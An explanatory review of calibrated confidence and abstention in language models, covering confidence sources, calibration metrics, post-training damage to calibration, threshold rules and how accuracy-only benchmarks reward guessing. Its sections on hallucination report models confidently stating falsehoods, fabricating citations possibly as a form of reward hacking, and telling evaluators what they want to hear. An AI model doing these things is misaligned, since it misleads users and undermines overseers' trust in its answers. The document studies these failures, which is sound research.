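# Calibrated confidence and abstention in language models

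## What a model's confidence is, and the two ways it can be good

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Work on calibrated confidence tries to give each answer a number for how likely it is to be right. Work on abstention uses that number to decide when the model should decline to answer or pass the question to a person or a stronger system. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a formula for grading probability forecasts in 1950, and researchers now use it to grade language models' confidence.

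### Training, and the three outcomes of a question

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but is an erratic assistant.

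Fine-tuning makes the pretrained model usable. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example questions with good responses. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare responses, and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. Two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model tries questions whose answers a program can check and receives a reward for each correct answer. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

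*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, step by step. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every response gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

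A finished model can respond to a question with a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Abstention here means declining because the answer would probably be wrong, which distinguishes it from refusing on grounds of harm, hedging and asking for clarification. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) prints a request for bomb-making instructions that an early version of the model answered and a later version refused. The later version refused because of the potential harm, not because it was less confident about the chemistry. A hedged answer ("possibly 1947, though I am not certain") is still an answer, and a grader marks it right or wrong like any other. Hedges can carry information, but a model that hedges on every response gives its reader no useful signal, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A request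 for clarification only postpones the answer until the user supplies missing information.

Low confidence can also have different causes, which a single confidence number does not distinguish. A model may not know the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century painter, even though it could be found in any good archive. Nobody knows what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. "When did the war end?" has many correct answers until the user names the war. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when more knowledge would reduce it and aleatoric when it comes from the question itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty and abstention for aleatoric. That is sound advice for a developer, but a model cannot retrain itself during a conversation, so if it has no sources to search, it should abstain on the painter as well. For the ambiguous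 question, asking which war the user means would be better than abstaining.

### Five sources of a confidence score

We write *c* for the confidence score attached to an answer and *q* for the true chance that the answer is right. Researchers get *c* in five common ways.

A language model computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, so getting them takes no extra computation. If it gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole string is their product, 0.684. Long answers get small products whatever their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of the product, 0.881. Both numbers apply to a particular wording, but the user cares about the meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, yet the model's probability for that answer is split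 among them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter.

A model can also state its confidence as a number. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives the example of GPT-3 correctly computing 952 − 55 = 897 and adding "Confidence: 61%". This works with any model that writes text, including commercial ones whose token probabilities are hidden. The request can take many forms. One prompt in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) asks for several guesses at once, with a probability for each. But the number changes with the wording of the request, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that most benchmarks use a single prompt template, as if the phrasing made no difference.

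Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of wording, because the replies are grouped by meaning. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times, with random sampling switched on, and seven replies mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, its confidence in Canberra is 70%. Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of each meaning. Higher values mean less confidence. The entropy is about 0.80 in this example and would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning. This method requires ten answers instead of one, and a model that repeats the same error every time will look certain.

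The fourth method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model the question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of the letter A, which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding examples helped. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

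Finally, a confidence score can come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. To train a probe, a researcher records the activations for a few thousand questions and marks each answer right or wrong. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers, but the trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Kadavath and colleagues built a similar predictor called P(IK), for "I know". It is an extra output, trained together with the rest of the model, that predicts from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly.

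### Calibration

The first way a confidence score can be good is by matching how often the answers are right. Of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A reliability diagram checks this by grouping answers into bins by confidence, say ten, and plotting the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a point from such a plot for practice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, at a similar probability, was right 55% of the time.

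Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, N the number of all answers, accₘ the share right in the bin and confₘ the average confidence there. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score does without bins. Set *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; the score is the average of (*c* − *y*)² over all answers, and lower is better. Its attraction is that honesty pays. For an answer with true chance *q*, the expected score is

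*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the model's stated confidence, and it is zero when *c* = *q*. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when *c* = *q*. It is largest at *q* = 0.5 and zero when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong.

### Ranking

Confidence is good in the second way when right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores themselves are. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order matters, so subtracting ten points from every score doesn't change AUROC.

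A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking its answers, or rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated. For example, two models might each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. The first gives every answer 60% confidence, while the second gives its right answers 99% and its wrong answers 95%.

| | Always says 60% | Says 99% if right, 95% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.374 |
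| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers kept at the best threshold | all 1,000, of which 600 right | 600, all right |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to answer, because any threshold keeps all of its answers or none. The second is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 97% removes every error. The first model still has the better Brier score here, even though that score reflects both qualities. A later section plots accuracy against the share of questions answered.

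The second model is also easier to repair. Someone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can learn that "99%" means right and "95%" means wrong, and relabel the scores as 100% and 0%. Standard methods remap scores this way without changing the answers, and *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares four of them. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by one common factor. Platt scaling can also shift them, which this example needs because temperature scaling alone can't bring a yes-or-no probability of 95% below 50%. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases. None of these methods can help the model that always says 60%, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. For abstention, then, good ranking is harder to get than calibration. Calibration becomes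 essential when someone has to read the number itself, or set a threshold based on how harmful an error would be before seeing any marked answers.

A low ECE also doesn't show that a scorer can separate right answers from wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares artificial scorers on a task where the model is right half the time. A scorer that assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but has an ECE of 0.25. One that assigns 50% to every answer has an ECE of 0. Even a scorer that picks numbers at random between 25% and 75% has a lower ECE than the perfect separator, about 0.125 if the bins are narrow.

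Bins can also hide errors by averaging them. Suppose half of a model's answers carry 91% confidence and are always right, and the other half carry 99% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Both groups fall in the same bin, the top tenth of the scale, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%. The measured error is therefore zero, even though each group's confidence is nine points off and the more confident group is less accurate. Smooth ECE, a newer variant, replaces the bins with a sliding average whose width depends on the data. This removes the dependence on bins, but a model that always states its average accuracy still scores zero.

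Both versions also require each answer to be clearly right or wrong. When reasonable people would give different answers, marking one as right and the rest as wrong makes the frequencies misleading. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) examines this problem in text continuation by comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of several people's responses to the same passage.

### Which source ranks best

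No source of confidence is best in every case. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares how well four of them separate questions where a model produced the answer from those where it failed, using the same questions for each. All four did better than chance, with scores ranging from 0.52, barely above chance, to 0.84. Agreement among twenty samples and P(True) both did better than the probe, but they also take more compute. Agreement requires generating twenty answers and P(True) requires an answer plus a second pass, while a probe or a stated rating needs only a single pass.

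How well P(True) works depends heavily on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared it with length-normalised token probabilities in five small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, P(True) raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite popular misconceptions, it raised that model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and lowered the small TinyLlama model's from 0.562 to 0.363. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. The difference between tasks is perhaps to be expected, because a model that has absorbed a misconception will endorse it when asked to check, whereas it may notice a slip in reasoning on a second look. Phalod also found that token probabilities without length normalisation were often a stronger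 baseline, so part of the gain on ARC-Challenge comes from comparing P(True) with a weak one.

Researchers disagree most about probes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains tested, and infers that activations hold more information about correctness than the model's stated confidence conveys. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test, comparing the probe with predictions made from features of the question alone, such as its topic. Using activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less, which is within the noise. The paper argues that activations must encode the decision whether to decline, because the model makes that decision internally, but need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends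 on the world as well as the answer.

A probe may therefore be recognising hard questions rather than bad answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so they contain some information about the particular attempt. Recognising hard questions is also useful for deciding which answers to withhold, at least while the questions resemble those used in training. The P(IK) score of Kadavath and colleagues, trained on trivia alone, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a test of completing passages from stories.

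The different sources of confidence scores do not seem to measure the same thing. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes two earlier results that suggest this. Kumaran found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. Miao and Ungar found that, inside the models, the direction that drives stated confidence is nearly at right angles to the one a probe uses to predict accuracy. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless we know which score it refers to.

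### Before and after post-training

Early findings were mixed. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models that classify text, and found them calibrated on material like their training data. On unfamiliar material, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the comparison models. But *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that models put very high probability on some wrong answers in question answering.

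The best-known evidence for calibration comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who tested pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and found the largest ones well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. Good calibration also required showing the model the lettered options before it chose one. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model rarely chose it. This is a problem for abstention, since "none of the above" is similar to "I don't know".

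A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* included two reliability diagrams for a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The pretrained model's results lie close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's do not, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of both halves in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its pretraining penalty by shifting some probability away from the most likely answer whenever that probability is 70%. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the penalty, so it should find a change this simple. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would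 help. They assume that pretraining finds such adjustments, and add the condition that the model must be able to predict, before it writes its first word, how its own answers will be distributed. Preference training and RLVR carry no such guarantee, because they reward the highest-scoring response rather than accurate probabilities.

They ran more than 650 experiments, and the results support this fairly well. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were calibrated in almost every case, including models with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly close to the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, but not after DPO was added. Base models that reasoned step by step through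 mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but won only a modest plurality of the samples.

The clearest measurements of the damage post-training does to calibration come from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tested five open base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence score. In Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training. The post-trained version was also about ten percentage points less accurate on this test, which can explain well under half of that rise. Across the pairs, wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common; in Qwen3 8B they went from 50 to 1,768. The chat format accounts for some of this increase. The post-trained Mistral 7B made 1,630 such errors in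 chat format and 864 when given the same bare prompts as the base model, which made 63.

Poor calibration after preference training can sometimes be repaired. Kadavath and colleagues found that one temperature setting, 2.5, largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on three separate tests, which suggests that preference training had inflated the confidence scores but left their order mostly intact. The results of Huang and colleagues are more worrying because in their models the ranking was lost too, and remapping the scores cannot restore it. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in the base models to 0.51 in the post-trained ones, and in 68% of the near-certain errors repeated sampling produced the same false name. I wouldn't generalise this to every task, because Yang and colleagues found that semantic entropy and sample agreement were still among the better training-free signals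 for a Qwen3 model on mathematics.

Later work treats it as settled that base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions. *SupportCal* (2026) starts from this assumption and uses the base model as a reference for correcting the post-trained one. RLVR separately does measurable damage to calibration, which the section on training a stated confidence covers. Little calibration data is public for the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

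### What "70% sure" can mean for one answer

An old objection is that a given answer is either right or wrong, so a 70% chance of its being right has no clear meaning. If the model picks its answers at random, the chance can mean how often it answers that question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and took the share of right ones as the true value, which makes *q* a real frequency for that question. But if the model always gives its single most probable answer, the frequency is 0 or 1.

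The 70% must then come from a group of similar questions, but the question belongs to many such groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) retells the logician John Venn's example of John Smith, aged 50, and how likely he is to die at 61. Smith is an Englishman and may also have consumption, and each description gives a different rate. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that practically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem. An answer about a little-known Welsh poet might get 85% when grouped with answers about literature, 60% with answers about Wales and 30% with answers about obscure people, and no fact settles which figure is correct.

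A model's probabilities can still be tested on groups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of a woman called Alice and her risk of dying within a year. We can't measure Alice's own probability, but with data we can measure the death rate in a large group she belongs to. If a model's average forecast for that group differs from the measured rate, the model must be wrong.

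Calibration over a whole test set is the weakest version of this check. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, half about famous people and half about obscure ones. It gets 95% of the first half right and 65% of the second, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. But a genealogist who asks only about obscure people will get wrong answers 35% of the time, not the 20% implied by the model's confidence. Having the model abstain below 75% confidence would prevent none of these errors, because its confidence is always 80%.

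Calibration can be checked within endlessly many groups of questions. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because the choice of group depends on what the forecasts are for. He proves that if forecasts are calibrated within each set of cases that carry the same stakes, the expected gains and losses add up to exactly the total that the decision-maker ends up with. Questions can share a group if a mistake on any of them would do about the same harm, but questions where a mistake would do far more harm need a separate check.

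The amount of data limits how finely the questions can be grouped. With 400 marked answers in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of two percentage points. With 25 answers, the standard error is eight points, and the genealogist's gap of fifteen points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If each group contained only one question, calibration would require a confidence of 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, and a model that could provide that would not need to abstain.

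## When answering beats abstaining, and why raw accuracy rewards guessing

Even a model that estimates its chance of being right accurately needs a rule for when to answer. The rule depends on the relative values of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. The engineer C. K. Chow derived it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. In 1970 he worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

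### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty. An answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of

*q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · (−*L*) = *q* − *L*(1 − *q*).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when *q* is greater than *L*(1 − *q*). Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*.

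At exactly *t*, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The table gives the thresholds for four penalties, with the expected score for answering at three levels of *q*.

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

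An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but not if it is 9. When the penalty is already high, even a large increase raises the confidence threshold for answering only a little. For example, increasing the penalty from 9 to 99 raises the threshold from 90% to 99%.

Rewarding abstention creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, then a model with probability *q* of being right earns *q* on average by answering and *t* by abstaining, so it should answer when *q* > *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this scheme into one that penalizes errors. With *t* = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. This conversion can't change which of two models scores higher.

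The rule also covers other payoffs. If a right answer scores *a*, an abstention *b* and a wrong answer −*w*, the threshold is (*b* + *w*)/(*a* + *w*). When abstaining has a downside, such as taking up a human reviewer's time, *b* is negative and the threshold is lower.

### What a guess is worth

Raw accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold for answering is 0. A wrong answer earns the same as an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score, and it raises the score on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On a four-option question, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

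Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and both answer the same 600 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first model abstains and the second guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time.

| | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 600 / 0 / 400 | 640 / 360 / 0 |
| Raw accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Points at *L* = 1 | 600 | 280 |
| Points at *L* = 3 | 600 | −440 |

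The guesser scores higher on raw accuracy even though it has no extra information and makes 360 errors. A penalty of more than one ninth of a point per error would reverse the ranking, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right would then lose points on average.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this incentive to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature* with an added experiment. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining produces models that make errors on rarely mentioned facts. Later training could teach a model to abstain on those facts, but the influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give no credit for abstaining. Developers tune and select their models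 by benchmark scores, so the models they release are good at guessing.

### Why pretraining produces errors

The pretraining step is a mathematical result that holds even if the training text contains no errors. It relates a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in sorting true statements from false ones. A language model can be used to sort statements because it assigns each one a probability, so those above a cut-off can be labelled "valid" and the rest "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, when half the statements in the sorting test are true and half are false. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from a false one will therefore also write false birthdays.

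A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as spelling, but it can learn a birthday only from text that states it. Its errors on birthdays therefore depend on how many the training text leaves out. A method from Alan Turing estimates this from the training text alone, using the share of examples that occur exactly once to approximate the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

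The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, which each have 364 wrong dates, if *s* = 0.20, *m* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the error rate is at least about 18% minus *δ*.

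The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is nearly tight by constructing a model that comes close to it. The model memorises every answer in its training text. On questions it has not seen answered, it says "I don't know" as often as people in the text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If people in the text usually state a birthday when the subject comes up, the model will usually guess one it hasn't seen, and those guesses will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

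*δ* is small when the model's own writing falls above a certain probability cut-off about as often as the training text does, which is different from the calibration of a confidence score. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar birthday would have a large *δ*, because it would abstain more often than its training text, but its confidence in the answers it did give could be perfectly accurate. The theorem therefore does not show that a model with calibrated confidence must make things up.

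The theorem also doesn't show that errors are inevitable after pretraining. The 2025 version describes a trivial system that never makes an error on factual questions. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Nor does the theorem account for every kind of error. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so few of them should count as facts seen once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest the reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

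### From benchmarks to guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten tests, drawn from four popular leaderboards in June 2025, treat abstention. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine graded each item, or each part of one, as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response containing factual errors could score 5 or 6.

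The survey is small and covers only prominent tests. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds, some of which do credit abstention. But the argument concerns prominent tests, and the survey clearly shows that the best-known scores of mid-2025 rewarded guessing.

The next premise is that these scores shape the models. Developers pay attention to them. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI announcements gave results on many of the same tests. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers in effect optimise the scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but the paper describes the practice without measuring it. The paper also gives an example of how raw accuracy can mislead a developer choosing between models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher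 accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors. The next section returns to this comparison.

Better tests for hallucination would not remove this incentive if developers still judged their models mainly by accuracy. A technique that made a model abstain more would raise its score on one specialised test and lower it on most of the others. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new ones.

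### Stating the penalty in the question

Error penalties are an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know the penalty and can decide when a guess is worthwhile. Most earlier work on language models applied the penalty only when scoring, so the model could not adjust its answers to it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. In the 2025 version of their paper, they call this an explicit confidence target. The instructions list the points for each outcome and tell the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 75% confident. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) In the *Nature* version, they call such questions "open-rubric" and prefer to state a reward for abstaining, because this makes the threshold obvious. If abstaining earns 75%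 of the credit, a guess is worthwhile when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Stating the penalty makes grading fair, since a developer can't complain that its model followed the wrong threshold. It also allows a single model to be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will beat one that rarely abstains only if the penalty turns out to be high. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust how readily it answers each question, and a tester can check whether it does.

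The *Nature* paper used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of early 2026 to test whether the scores would give developers an incentive to adopt a consistency check, a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; if not, it abstains.

The table shows average scores without and with the check. The prompt contained only the question when the rubric was hidden, and also specified the reward for abstaining when the rubric was stated.

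| | Hidden, *L* = 0 | Hidden, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is raw accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The second column uses the same responses but subtracts a point for each error, so the difference between the columns is the error rate. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its accuracy fell by ten percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

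With stated rubrics every score improved, but the gain at a penalty of 0 didn't come from the check. Abstaining is pointless at that penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The third column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little when the model has to answer. It doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy. The results suggest that a stated rubric lets a developer use the second attempt in whichever way suits the question.

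At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the reward for abstaining. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than all four. Even a fairly accurate model can score below zero. In the hidden-rubric results, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 71% of questions and wrong on 28%, which at a penalty of 3 gives a score of 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13.

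### Do benchmark scores cause the guessing?

The experiment shows what the scores reward, but not that the rewards made the models guess. A base model makes up birthdays before any developer has tuned it for a leaderboard, so the models may guess because later training failed to remove this behavior.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a closely related explanation, that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. He preregistered his predictions and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models from different stages of training. The share of responses with a made-up citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly asking the post-trained models for citations raised their share from 34% to 74%.

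So far this fits the incentive explanation. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest for questions whose real sources are obscure, where he thought fabrication would be most likely, and it was not. Testing three more models gave the same result. Most of the rise had also already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which uses example responses but no rewards. Developers may have chosen those examples with benchmarks in mind, but a reward can't have been the direct cause at that stage. Naboulsi notes that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will produce citations when asked. He concludes that settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

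Evaluation does not have to reward guessing. Besides right-or-wrong scores, developers train models on comparisons between responses, which may expose a guess that a single grade would not. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses such comparisons with an economic model in which evaluators try to pick the better-informed response. It finds that comparison can keep a system truthful when the system has real information. However, extensions of the economic model bring back some hallucination, including a tendency to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

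Some evidence also suggests that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lower its raw accuracy on SimpleQA, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Benchmark incentives are probably one cause of guessing, since developers whose models abstain are clearly at a disadvantage on benchmarks, but nobody has shown that they are the main cause. A later section covers experiments that reward abstention during training, which provide more direct evidence.

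### Who sets the penalty

A net score with a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which is too low for some uses and too high for others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can hold. In both versions of the paper, they write that a penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They settle for stating a somewhat arbitrary penalty and testing several values.

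That works for a test but less well in ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a developer fixes the threshold at 75%. Someone writing a pub quiz, for whom a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, misses useful answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Someone checking a drug dose may face a penalty of 9 or far more. For that person, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected value of −1 or worse, but the model still gives it. Since no single threshold suits both people, the model could infer the stakes from the question, as a careful professional would, and a test with hidden penalties that vary by context could measure how well it does this. Or it could state its confidence and let each reader apply their own threshold, which requires the stated confidence to be calibrated.

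Developers' guidelines for how their models should behave don't set a specific confidence threshold for answering. OpenAI's Model Spec, as Kalai and colleagues summarise its December 2025 version, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any error penalty greater than zero produces that ranking, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%. The ranking does rule out raw accuracy, which treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This is a standard for reporting confidence, and it doesn't specify how confident Claude must be to give an answer.

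### Does stating the penalty change what models do?

If models responded well to stated stakes, a company could simply write the penalty into its prompt. In the *Nature* experiment, the models responded to some extent. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose in all cases but one, and without the consistency check, stating a penalty of 1 raised their scores by 0.03 to 0.20. Other experiments found much weaker responses.

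In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, with stated points for right and wrong answers. In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA science questions. When the researchers removed the question and presented the same choice as a simple gamble, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently recognize a bad gamble, but didn't apply this when they also had a question to answer.

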